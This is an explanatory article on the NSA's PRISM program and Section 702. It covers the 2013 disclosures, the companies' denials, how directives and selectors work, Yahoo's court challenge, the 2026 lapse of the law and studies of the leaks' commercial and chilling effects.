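# PRISM, Section 702 and how technology companies responded with transparency reports

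## The 2013 disclosures and the terms needed to follow them

PRISM is the code name under which the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, collects emails, chats, files and other account data from American internet companies. It does so under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel the companies to help. PRISM became public on June 6, 2013, when The Guardian and The Washington Post published stories based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The stories named nine companies, most of which issued denials within hours. A legal duty of secrecy kept them from explaining what they did hand over.

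In June 2013, technology companies responded to the PRISM disclosures with statements that were mostly accurate, but many readers did not believe them. Over the following years, the companies published counts of government demands, posted statements they intended to remove if they received a secret order, and sued over how much they could reveal. AI developers that share findings from testing their models with security agencies now face the same questions about what they can tell the public and whether telling it helps them.

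### The legal instruments

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 to govern surveillance for foreign intelligence. Under its original procedure, the government must go to a special court, the FISA Court, for each target and show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power, such as a government or a terrorist group, or an agent of one. The Chief Justice appoints the court's 11 members, all federal judges. The court meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. Appeals go to the FISA Court of Review.

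Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, does not require a separate court order for each target. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) is the fullest public account of it. The Board is an independent federal agency that reviews how counterterrorism programs affect privacy. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want to gather. The FISA Court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' information, but it does not see who the targets are. The government may target only foreigners it reasonably believes to be outside the United States, but it can also collect messages that Americans send to those targets.

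A company's obligation under Section 702 comes from a directive, a written order from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The company may challenge the directive in the FISA Court, and the government may ask the court to enforce it.

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge, but only to get subscriber and billing records, never the content of messages. In November 2008 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the statute governing these letters covered only name, address, length of service and toll billing records. Some internet companies then refused to supply anything more, according to emptywheel's *About Apple's Dead Warrant Canary*, a post on a blog about surveillance law. The FBI turned instead to Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 counterterrorism law, which let it ask the FISA Court to order a company to produce records.

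Most of these demands come with a nondisclosure requirement, often called a gag order, which legally bars the recipient from revealing the demand. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told ABC News in 2013 that a company with an order under the 2008 law could not disclose anything about it, including that it existed.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What the company hands over | What a judge decides |
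|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional FISA order | FISA Court | Communications of a particular target | Whether there is probable cause about that target |
| Section 702 directive | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | For PRISM, communications to or from accounts the government specifies | Whether the yearly certification and its rules are lawful |
| Section 215 order | FISA Court | Records, such as call logs | Whether the records are relevant to an investigation |
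| National security letter | FBI | Subscriber and billing records | Nothing before the letter goes out |

### The slides

Most of what outsiders know about PRISM comes from a 41-slide presentation, dated April 2013, that the NSA prepared for its senior analysts. Snowden wanted the Post to publish all of it within 72 hours, but Barton Gellman, the reporter he had approached, would not promise that. The paper consulted government officials about possible harm and then printed four slides, as Gellman explained in an article collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post, by The Washington Post* (2014). More slides came out later, piecemeal, in France, Germany and Brazil. According to Electrospaces' *What is known about NSA's PRISM program* (2014), a blog article that reproduces every known slide, 18 of the 41 have never appeared.

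One of the first four listed the companies and the date on which collection from each began.

| Year | Companies added, with the date on the slide |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Microsoft (September 11) |
| 2008 | Yahoo (March 12) |
| 2009 | Google (January 14), Facebook (June 3), PalTalk (December 7) |
| 2010 | YouTube (September 24) |
| 2011 | Skype (February 2), AOL (March 31) |
| 2012 | Apple (October, no day given) |

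Two of the slide's dates differ from other accounts. The Post put Microsoft's entry in May 2007, four months before the date on the slide. Documents that the government declassified in September 2014 show that Yahoo refused when officials first approached it in October 2007, lost in court, and began surveillance of the listed accounts on May 12, 2008, two months after the date on the slide. The slide's date for Yahoo may mark some earlier legal or administrative step.

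According to the speaker's notes, 98 percent of PRISM's output came from Yahoo, Google and Microsoft. The notes add that "we need to make sure we don't harm these sources." NSA officials regarded the companies' names as the program's most sensitive secret because they feared that companies would pull out if exposed. In 2012 the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary for the White House, cited PRISM data in 1,477 items, and nearly one in seven NSA reports drew on it.

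### "Direct access"

The dispute grew out of a line on a slide that read "Collection directly from the servers of these U.S. Service Providers", followed by the names of nine companies. The Guardian and The Washington Post both took this to mean that the NSA could access the companies' servers on its own. The Guardian's opening sentence, preserved in Common Dreams' *NSA Taps in to Systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and others* (2013), said the agency had "direct access to the systems" of the companies. The press critique *How did mainstream media get the NSA PRISM story so hopelessly wrong?* singled out a stronger claim later in the article, that the NSA could "directly and unilaterally seize the communications off the companies' servers." *U.S. intelligence mining data from nine U.S. Internet companies* (Gellman and Poitras, 2013) reported that the NSA and the FBI were "tapping directly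 into the central servers" and that the companies "participate knowingly."

By the next day the Post had rewritten its article. The new headline led with the companies' denials, and the first sentence attributed the claim about the servers to a top-secret document. The article now said that analysts tracked "foreign targets", where it had earlier said they could track "a person's movements and contacts." The Post had removed the phrase "participate knowingly", as The Next Web's *WaPost backtracks on claim tech companies 'participate knowingly' in PRISM data collection* (2013) pointed out, and now described the companies as firms "whose cooperation is essential." A new paragraph suggested that the NSA author might have been imprecise. The Post's website did not mention these changes, according to Nextgov's *What Did Tech Companies Know About the NSA* (2013).

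The Washington Post removed its statement that the companies participated knowingly but kept, with an attribution, the mistaken claim about tapping central servers. On June 8 the government released a fact sheet, available in Lawfare's *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013), which described PRISM as an internal government computer system and said officials obtained all the data "with the knowledge of the provider", on the basis of a written directive. So the companies did participate knowingly, in the sense that they knew they were answering Section 702 demands.

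The revised article's explanation for the conflict was probably mistaken too. It cited a second classified report, which described NSA managers sending instructions "directly to equipment installed at company-controlled locations." Electrospaces traces the passage to a draft history of an earlier surveillance program that ended in January 2007, before PRISM began. That program involved the telephone and cable companies that run the internet's backbone. Collection from that backbone, called upstream collection, does use equipment at the carriers' sites.

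How PRISM collected data became clear only slowly. *The Washington Post on Prism*, a commentary by Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, pointed to reporting by Declan McCullagh of the technology site CNET, whose anonymous source, a former official, blamed the confusion on a misread slide. The Guardian meanwhile published another slide, which listed collection "directly from the servers" beside upstream collection from cables. "Directly" there distinguishes data stored by a company from data in transit, and does not specify who operates the machines. Some journalists read it the other way, as the title of The Next Web's *Leaked slide refutes US Internet companies claims* (2013) indicates. In October, the French paper Le Monde finally published the slide that should have settled the matter. It shows that the NSA has no direct relationship with the providers under PRISM and gets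 the data through the FBI.

The Oversight Board confirmed this in July 2014, in the pages on acquisition in its report (copy at the National Security Archive). The NSA picks the target and the selector, an identifier such as an email address. The FBI, acting for the NSA, sends the selector to a company that has already received a directive, and the company must turn over the communications to and from that selector. The Board did not name the companies because the government had not declassified their names, so it illustrated the process with an invented "USA-ISP Company."

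Glenn Greenwald, the Guardian's lead reporter on the story, stood by the phrase "direct access." He later explained that he meant the NSA can tell the companies what it wants and then get it. That fairly describes the result for a person whose account is on the NSA's list, but for everyone else there is a large difference between this arrangement and direct access to the servers. In September 2012, about 45,000 selectors were under PRISM collection at companies with hundreds of millions of users. An agency with unrestricted access to the servers would not have needed to submit a list.

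### Which denials were accurate

Facebook, Yahoo, Apple and Google all denied giving the government direct access to their servers, and the later slides and the Board's report indicate that they were right. Microsoft worded its statement the most carefully. It said that it provided data only under a legally binding order or subpoena, complied only with orders about specific accounts or identifiers, and took no part in any "broader voluntary national security program." Every clause was true of PRISM, because directives are binding and selectors are specific, but a casual reader would have thought that Microsoft had nothing to do with the program.

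Apple's statement "We have never heard of PRISM" was probably true, since PRISM was the name of a government system and a company could receive a directive without learning it. Its spokesman's next statement to the Post, that any agency wanting customer data "must get a court order," was less accurate, because no court issues orders for individual accounts under Section 702. Apple may have meant the FISA Court's yearly approval, but if the company joined in October 2012, as the slide indicates, the statement gave customers a wrong idea of how much a judge had reviewed.

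On June 7, Miller's *Tech Companies Concede to Surveillance Program* (2013) reported in The New York Times that technology companies had bristled at government requests for easier ways to turn over data, but that many had "cooperated at least a bit." According to KUNC's summary in *Tech Giants Deny Granting NSA 'Direct Access' To Servers* (2013), seven firms had negotiated with the government: Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook, AOL, Apple and PalTalk. Twitter had declined to make it easier to turn over data. According to an excerpt of the story in NNSquad's *Tech Companies, Bristling, Concede to Federal Surveillance Program*, officials had essentially asked the companies to put up a locked mailbox and give the government the key. Facebook built such a system, and company lawyers reviewed each request before data went into it.

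None of this contradicted the denials of direct access, but it showed how much they had left out. Reason's *Tech Giants Lobby for Permission to Reveal Data on Government Surveillance Orders* called them "carefully worded", with "some wiggle room". Techdirt's *More Details On PRISM Revealed* judged both the original story and the denials substantially true, the latter with "a bit of doublespeak." The gag orders made such omissions hard to avoid. A company under a directive could truthfully deny giving direct access to its servers, but it could not describe what it actually did, and only that description was likely to persuade a sceptic.

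Officials' statements did not make the companies more credible. In *DNI Statement on Activities Authorized Under Section 702 of FISA*, Director of National Intelligence James Clapper (2013) confirmed on June 6 that the collection existed and complained of "numerous inaccuracies" in the two stories without identifying any. In March, he had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. The day before the PRISM stories appeared, The Guardian had published a court order that contradicted his testimony.

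### PRISM and the phone records

That court order concerned a different program. Issued under Section 215, it required a subsidiary of the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA the logs of all its customers' calls. The two disclosures came a day apart and the public soon confused them, but Clapper's office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, treated them separately from the start and addressed the order in a separate statement, *DNI Statement on Recent Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information* (2013).

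Under Section 215, the NSA collected call records in bulk inside the United States from people under no suspicion, but not the content of their calls. Under PRISM, it collects the content of communications, but only for selectors that analysts have chosen individually because they believe a foreigner abroad uses them. The Oversight Board found the programs different enough to need separate reports. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, the Board concluded that the phone program exceeded what its statute allowed and that the Section 702 program was lawful. The Board did have reservations about parts of Section 702, chiefly the unknown number of Americans' communications collected along with the targets' and the searches that agencies then run for particular Americans.

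Critics of surveillance made a similar distinction. Rosenzweig quoted the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian, who said that the 2008 law explicitly permits something like PRISM, whereas the phone program required twisting or breaking the law. He feared that the Post's errors about PRISM would discredit the sounder reporting on phone records. By 2016 the Post's editorial board was calling PRISM "clearly legal" and "not clearly threatening to privacy". Fortune (2016) reported this with some surprise, since the Post had won a Pulitzer Prize for exposing the program.

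Confusion between Section 215 and Section 702 persisted, and it can mislead readers of company statements. In 2014 a technology news site still gave Section 215 as the legal basis of PRISM, an error that emptywheel corrected. The site was discussing a footnote in Apple's first transparency report, of late 2013, in which Apple said it had never received a Section 215 order. The NSA's slide shows Apple supplying data under Section 702 from October 2012. Both can be true, because a company's statement about one legal authority does not cover government demands made under another.

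## How data moves from a company to the NSA under Section 702

In 2013 the companies could not fully explain PRISM, partly because they were forbidden to and partly because they saw only the middle of the process. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues by the same process under a court approval that lasts until March 2027. To follow the process from start to finish, suppose a shipping agent in Dubai has an email account with a fictional American company, Northmail, and an NSA analyst suspects the agent of buying parts for a foreign nuclear program.

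### Certification and directive

Before an analyst picks a target, the government submits yearly certifications to the FISA Court, along with three sets of rules. The targeting rules govern how analysts establish that someone is a foreigner abroad. The minimization rules limit what agencies may keep and share about Americans, and the querying rules cover later searches of the data. The heads of the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center add sworn statements. In 2023 the government filed all this in March and the court approved it on April 11, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2023).

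The court can approve the certifications for up to a year or order the government to correct them, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. Northmail does not take part in this stage.

A company's part begins with a directive. Directives are classified, but the FISA Court quoted one at length in *In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive* (2022), an opinion the government released with heavy redactions a year later. The directive required a company to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, while keeping the collection secret and disrupting the targets' service as little as possible. The quoted passage named no accounts and said the government would identify selectors "from time to time." A company can therefore be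 under a directive before it receives any selectors, and one directive covers every account the government adds while it is in force.

The company in that case also had a redacted copy of the court opinion approving the certifications, and it received more of the text after asking. Northmail's lawyers might therefore know the program's rules in outline.

### From the selector to the delivery

The analyst wants the shipping agent's messages. The analyst must have grounds to believe that the agent is a foreigner abroad and must expect the account to yield foreign intelligence. No judge reviews the choice of target. The agent need not be suspected of anything, because FISA's definition of foreign intelligence includes information about the conduct of American foreign affairs. A diplomat or an oil executive could therefore be a proper target. In 2024 Congress added the international trade in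 drugs that cause overdose deaths to the definition.

The FBI sends the shipping agent's email address to Northmail. Northmail's staff can see the address and their own records about the customer, such as billing details and login times, but not the analyst's reasons for targeting the agent. They can confirm that the account exists and that the demand comes under a valid directive, but they cannot judge whether the agent belongs on the NSA's list. The legal review that the companies described in 2013 could not assess this either.

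Northmail then delivers the messages to and from the account. Any other data it can supply depends on what it stores. Apple's list of what a FISA order can require includes photos, email and device backups held in its cloud, plus subscriber details and connection records, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on a privacy news site. If the agent uses end-to-end encryption, only the people writing to each other have the keys, so Northmail can hand over only scrambled text and records of who connected when.

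The agent has also been writing to a valve manufacturer in Ohio. The government receives those messages too, because Northmail must deliver both sides of the correspondence. Officials call this incidental collection.

### Searches of the stored messages

After delivery, the company does not see what happens to the data. The NSA receives everything that PRISM collects, while the CIA and the FBI receive a selected portion, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report. Each agency stores its share and searches it under its own court-approved rules.

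Suppose that a year later an FBI agent investigating illegal exports wants to search the stored data for the Ohio manufacturer's name. Because this search, called a query, uses an American's name, the agent normally needs prior approval from a supervisor or an FBI attorney. If the manufacturer were running for office or owned a newspaper, the agent would need approval from the FBI's Deputy Director. With narrow exceptions, agents may not run queries solely to find evidence of an ordinary crime. No judge takes part in the process, and no one notifies Northmail of the search.

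The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The true figures may be higher. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the program, told Congress in January that the FBI had not tracked all of its searches. The FISA Court reportedly criticized agencies in a still-unpublished March 2026 opinion for using filtering tools to pick out Americans' messages without logging this as a query.

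Critics want the FBI to obtain a warrant before it searches for the Ohio manufacturer. The think tank CSIS, in *Section 702*, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as an FBI agent investigating tax fraud can get a suspect's returns from the tax authority. The FISA Court has sided with the government four times. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because the manufacturer knows the government will read its tax return and did not write to Dubai expecting the same. In February 2025 a federal district court in New York, in *Hasbajrami*, became the first to hold that such searches require a warrant. As of March 2026, the case was before an appeals court (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

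### Upstream collection

If the shipping agent used a mail company in Dubai with no American presence, the FBI would have no provider like Northmail to approach. The agent's messages might still cross cables in the United States, where upstream collection could capture them, because a directive can reach data passing through a carrier as well as data stored by a mail company, as emptywheel notes.

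The Oversight Board described other differences in 2014. Upstream collection takes in telephone calls as well as internet traffic. The raw results go only to the NSA, not to the CIA or FBI. Upstream collection also screens a stream that carries many people's messages, whereas Northmail opens one account. For years this let the NSA take messages that merely mentioned a selector. If two strangers quoted the shipping agent's address in an email, the NSA could have collected that email even though neither was a target. Congress restricted this practice, known as "abouts" collection, from 2018 and banned it in 2024.

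Upstream collection can also pick up a Northmail customer's messages in transit without any demand to Northmail. Even if the law let Northmail publish the exact number of selectors it received, that number would not measure how much of its customers' mail the NSA had collected.

### Yahoo's challenge

If the FISA Court finds that a company's petition against a directive is not frivolous, it must rule within 30 days of assigning the case to a judge. It can grant the petition only if the directive fails the requirements of Section 702 or is otherwise unlawful. If the company still refuses after the court orders it to comply, the court can hold it in contempt. The statute sets no fixed fine, and the $250,000 a day that both sides now quote comes from Yahoo's case.

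Yahoo's case arose under the Protect America Act, a temporary law passed in August 2007 that preceded Section 702. The Act let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorize collection aimed at people abroad without a court order for each target. Yahoo refused to comply with the directives it received and argued that collection without individual warrants violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

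The act expired in February 2008 while the case was under way, but the FISA Court held that the directives were still in force because the act had preserved them until their own end dates. It also rejected Yahoo's constitutional argument. The government then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week that Yahoo held out, according to kt-boy's *Yahoo Faced $250,000-Day Fine for Not Giving U.S. Data* (2014), a repost of a news story. At that rate, four weeks of refusal would have cost about $26 million and ten weeks about $1.8 billion. Yahoo gave in that May but continued its appeal.

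The FISA Court of Review ruled against Yahoo that August. It held that the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement has an exception for foreign intelligence, and that the government's safeguards made the surveillance reasonable. The judges said Yahoo had offered no evidence of actual harm. Yahoo could hardly have had any, because it knew which accounts' data it had handed over but could not see whether the agencies misused it.

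The ruling was published months later with Yahoo's name blacked out. Meanwhile, the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports, the government had the court's permission to show papers from the case to other companies, and did so to persuade them to comply. Yahoo's customers could not learn of the challenge, though lawyers at rival firms could learn that it had failed. When the PRISM slides appeared in 2013, they listed Yahoo alongside companies that had never gone to court, and secrecy kept Yahoo from explaining the difference.

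The papers, about 1,500 pages in all, became public on September 11, 2014, when the FISA Court of Review (2014) unsealed the parts the government had declassified, after government lawyers and Yahoo's discussed the redactions. In a statement quoted by PBS, Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, said the papers showed "how we had to fight every step of the way". According to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*, Bell added that portions were still classified and unknown even to Yahoo's own team. The release helped Yahoo's reputation somewhat, but it came six years after the decision, too late to influence it.

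### Payments to companies

Section 702 entitled companies to compensation at the prevailing rate for the help they gave under a directive. Outsiders know little about the amounts. In August 2013 The Guardian published part of an NSA newsletter from December 2012. The FISA Court had objected in 2011 to part of the upstream collection, and the government had extended its expiring certifications several times while it fixed the problem. According to the newsletter, the extensions cost the PRISM companies "millions of dollars" to implement, and an NSA division covered the cost. Yahoo told The Guardian that it had asked for reimbursement, as federal law allowed. Facebook denied ever having received compensation for answering a government data request.

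The carriers appear to have received far more. The Washington Post reported the same month, from leaked budget documents, that the NSA expected to pay telecommunications companies $278 million in the 2013 fiscal year for access to their networks. A PRISM slide listed that program's cost as about $20 million a year. A share of $20 million would have been trivial for firms the size of Google or Microsoft, and it seems an unlikely motive for cooperating when refusal risked fines like those Yahoo faced.

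### The wider definition of a provider

Yahoo lost, but another company, whose name the government still withholds, later won. The 2022 opinion that quotes the directive was a ruling on that company's petition. Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey directives. The company accepted that it was one for some of its business but denied it for one particular service. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the FISA Court agreed that each service had to be considered separately. A provider of electronic communication service must itself give users the ability to send or receive messages, and making a product that people use to reach someone else's message service is not enough. For example, a smartphone manufacturer does not become an email provider because people read email on its phones. Contreras modified the directive, and the Court of Review affirmed the ruling in 2023.

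Congress responded in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years and broadened the definition of a provider. The definition now includes any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. The act exempts hotels and other public accommodations, dwellings, community facilities and places that serve food.

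The Brennan Center objected to the 2024 definition because nearly every American business provides some service and has a wifi router. It also pointed out that a commercial landlord, unlike Gmail, could not pick out one person's messages, so the landlord would have to give the NSA access to the equipment itself and trust the agency to keep only the targets' traffic. In 2013, technology companies denied giving the NSA this kind of direct access.

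The Senate Intelligence Committee said the change was far narrower. In its statement of intent, published in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), it called the new wording a "technical modification". Supporters said the wording closed the gap the FISA Court had opened for one type of provider, reportedly data centers, but the type is classified. When the committee proposed to limit the definition later that year, its text set the limit by reference to classified information, as the privacy group Restore the Fourth complained. A company therefore cannot tell from the act whether it is covered, and the public cannot check officials' claim that the change is narrow. The broad wording was still the law in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a Senate bill introduced in the current Congress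 would cut it back.

### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 act set Section 702 to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress passed two short extensions while members argued over whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans. On April 29 the House voted 235–191 to renew it until April 2029, but on June 5 the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up that bill.

In early June President Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official and political loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 said they would not renew it with Pulte in charge of the intelligence agencies. A temporary extension failed in the House, 198–218, AP reported. Trump then nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor more acceptable to both parties, but too late to keep the law from expiring on June 12.

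Collection continued despite the lapse. The FISA Court had approved new certifications on March 17, 2026, and under rules Congress wrote for such a lapse, existing certifications and directives stay in force until they expire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), companies can still challenge a directive in the FISA Court, the court can still punish refusal as contempt, and companies that comply are still protected from lawsuits by customers. Northmail's duties are therefore the same in December 2026 as they were in May.

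Some lawmakers feared that a company would test this in court and stop delivering data while it did. Yahoo had already tried the argument. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) notes that Congress strengthened the saving clause after a similar lapse in 2008. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, agreed in WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, an NPR story, that the lapse was not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to take any risk. Events have so far supported the calmer view. Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the volume of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a briefing from the policy newsletter Banner and Backbone. He still wanted a prompt renewal in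 case companies began to refuse.

Congress had not renewed the law by December 4, 2026. Republicans lose control of both chambers on January 3, and some senior Democrats want to renew it before then. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push by Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees. Senator Ron Wyden opposes them because he wants a warrant requirement, and he said he had never felt so close to real reform.

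Warner thinks renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. The most likely one is the annual defense bill, and more than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on November 12 to oppose adding renewal to it without a proper debate and vote. Some key lawmakers fear that the defense bill itself will fail for the first time in decades, over the war with Iran and a spending total of more than $1 trillion, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) reprinted Himes's remark that if the December attempt fails, "we'll do something in the first quarter."

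The court's approval expires on March 17, 2027. Without a new law, the government would then generally have to return to FISA's original procedure and show probable cause for each target. It had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. The shipping agent in Dubai might meet the probable cause standard if the analyst's suspicion is sound, but the diplomat's private contacts and the oil executive probably would not.

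## What the disclosures cost the companies

Foreign customers could not find out whether their accounts were among the NSA's selectors. After June 2013 they had to decide whether to leave their data with American companies, with little information beyond denials that many people doubted. By mid-August analysts had forecast that this distrust would cost the industry from $21.5 billion to $180 billion by 2016. The sales losses documented since then are far smaller. The lasting damage was legal, and it began with a complaint in Ireland less than three weeks after the first PRISM stories.

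### The forecasts

The lowest figure came from *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (2013) by Daniel Castro, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Castro started from projections of what customers outside the United States would spend each year on cloud computing, meaning storage and processing rented over the internet. He estimated the loss by multiplying each year's spending by the share of it he expected American companies to lose because of the leaks.

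| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending outside the US | $75.9bn | $84.8bn | $113.9bn |
| US companies' share without PRISM | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Share in the low forecast | 80% | 73% (rounded) | 65% |
| Share in the high forecast | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Loss in the low forecast | $3.8bn | $6.4bn | $11.4bn |
| Loss in the high forecast | $3.8bn | $8.5bn | $22.8bn |

In the high forecast for 2016, American companies get 55 percent of a $113.9 billion market instead of 75 percent, or $62.6 billion instead of $85.4 billion. That $22.8 billion loss is almost two-thirds of the three-year total of $35 billion. The low and high forecasts are identical in 2014 and only $2.1 billion apart in 2015. The size of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the market American companies would lose by 2016, when each percentage point is worth about $1.1 billion. If Castro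 had kept the gap at the five points he assumed for 2014, his three-year total would have been $13.7 billion.

His evidence for the larger gaps was a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran among its members in June and July 2013. Ten percent of respondents from outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider, and 56 percent said they would be less likely to use one. Castro concluded that American companies might lose 10 to 20 percent of the foreign market. But a customer who cancels one project may keep several others, and the respondents answered within weeks of the headlines. Castro admitted that the data were "still thin".

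He also expected the American share to fall from 85 to 75 percent without any leak, as foreign rivals grew, so a falling share after 2013 would not by itself show damage from PRISM. Even in his high forecast of losses, American cloud sales abroad rise from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $62.6 billion in 2016. The $35 billion is growth that companies would miss out on, which makes it very hard to check against their accounts.

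James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought Castro's figure was too low. In Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, he started with Castro's $35 billion and added $10 billion for American customers who would avoid American providers for their overseas business. If customers came to fear other governments' spying as much as the NSA's, he estimated, cloud providers outside the United States would lose another $35 billion. The rest of the hosting and outsourcing market, which Forrester put at three times the size of the cloud market, would lose about $100 billion more. The total is $180 billion, of which $45 billion falls on American companies. Staten called this scenario "probably unrealistic", because most firms already relied on outside providers and valued the service more than they feared surveillance. He stressed the same point to the trade press, according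 to eWeek's *NSA Snooping Likely to Damage U.S. Cloud Services Industry*.

Forrester revised its view in the spring of 2015, when *PRISM's Business Impact* put the three-year loss to American cloud and outsourcing vendors at $47 billion and described the earlier fears as overblown. Fewer than a third of companies outside the United States had moved data away from American partners, and most had responded by encrypting more of it. The trade press compared the new figure with the old $180 billion, as in ChannelWeb's *PRISM impact on cloud was 'overblown'*, but the two figures cover different companies. Staten's sum included $45 billion for American vendors, slightly less than the new figure.

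Forrester now estimated the loss in cloud services and platforms at a little over $500 million for 2014 to 2016, about a fortieth of Castro's low forecast. Nearly all of the $47 billion therefore came from outsourcing, which Castro had not counted. Forrester's revised figure is also an estimate of spending that did not happen, and no company recorded it as a loss.

### Contracts and sales

The best-known lost contract was Verizon's with the German government, for which it ran departmental communications services. In June 2014 the German Interior Ministry announced that it would end the contract, citing the NSA affair. Deutsche Telekom was to take over the work. Verizon was not on the PRISM slide, but Snowden's leaks included a Section 215 order for its customers' call records, so the loss was a consequence of the leaks in general rather than of PRISM specifically.

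Deutsche Telekom had also been making its case for years. In 2011 Reinhard Clemens, the head of its T-Systems division, argued for a German or European cloud certificate, saying that American providers would hand over data from anywhere in the world if their government forced them to. PRISM made German companies' existing case much stronger, but nobody can say how many contracts they would have won without it. Other rivals also reported gains. Castro cites Artmotion, a Swiss hosting company whose revenue rose 45 percent in the month after the leaks, though that figure is self-reported and covers only one month.

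Sales figures show no slump in cloud services. Amazon's cloud division, which was not listed on the PRISM slide, sold $4.6 billion of services in 2014 and $12.2 billion in 2016. These worldwide totals don't show whether Amazon would have grown faster abroad without the leaks.

### Searches and page views

Researchers also studied whether people's online behavior showed a loss of trust. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google Trends, which reports how popular search terms are, to track 282 terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013. Some terms came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Independent raters scored every term for sensitivity. After the leaks, Google searches for certain sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent. Americans searched slightly less for words that might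 interest the government but did not cut back on personally embarrassing ones such as "escorts". Users in other countries did, according to Priceonomics, a data journalism site.

A 5 percent drop is modest, and it is hard to interpret because Google Trends reports each term's share of all searches, scaled from 0 to 100, rather than the number of searches. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, called the effect small but definite and noted that total searches kept growing. The number of people searching for these terms may therefore have barely fallen. The data also stop in mid-December 2013.

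The legal scholar Jonathon Penney tried to get around these problems with Wikipedia, which publishes actual counts of page views. For a 2016 article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, he chose 48 English-language articles that matched the Department of Homeland Security's "terrorism" keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in all. He also recruited 415 people online to rate the topics, and asked how likely they were to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so on average they did not expect to be strongly deterred.

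Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell 19 percent, from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards. Averages can mislead when readership is already rising or falling, so Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leaks and measured the drop between them. It was 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013.

The article on Hamas distorted this result. Its views rose to 928,533 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during wars in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the immediate drop was about 24 percent, and the trend in total views reversed from a rise of 41,421 a month to a fall of 26,092 a month. With it, the change in trend was not statistically significant. Penney had good reason to remove the article, since the wars explain the spikes, but his evidence for a long-term effect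 depends on removing it.

English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15 percent of its traffic in June 2013. Penney subtracted this, which left a drop of about 10 points specific to the terrorism articles. For comparison, traffic to articles about infrastructure, such as "Bridge", fell by 2 percent, and traffic to the most popular articles on the site did not change significantly. Traffic to articles about security agencies fell by 7 or 19 percent depending on the method, but neither drop was statistically significant. The comparisons support the idea that the news frightened some readers away from terrorism topics, and they indicate an effect closer to a tenth than a third.

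Neither study measured trust in a particular company. Wikipedia was not part of PRISM, so a reader who avoided its page on dirty bombs was presumably afraid of the government. Someone who stopped typing a word into Google may have lost faith in Google, moved to another search engine or given up on the subject, and Google Trends data cannot show which. A study by Sören Preibusch, which Penney reviews, comes closer to measuring trust because it used data from Bing, owned by Microsoft, another company on the slide. It also used data on Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the leaks and that the changes "faded quickly", though his data end in January 2014. In Germany, the share of internet users who mistrusted how governments and companies handled data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only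 a minority reported managing their own data differently.

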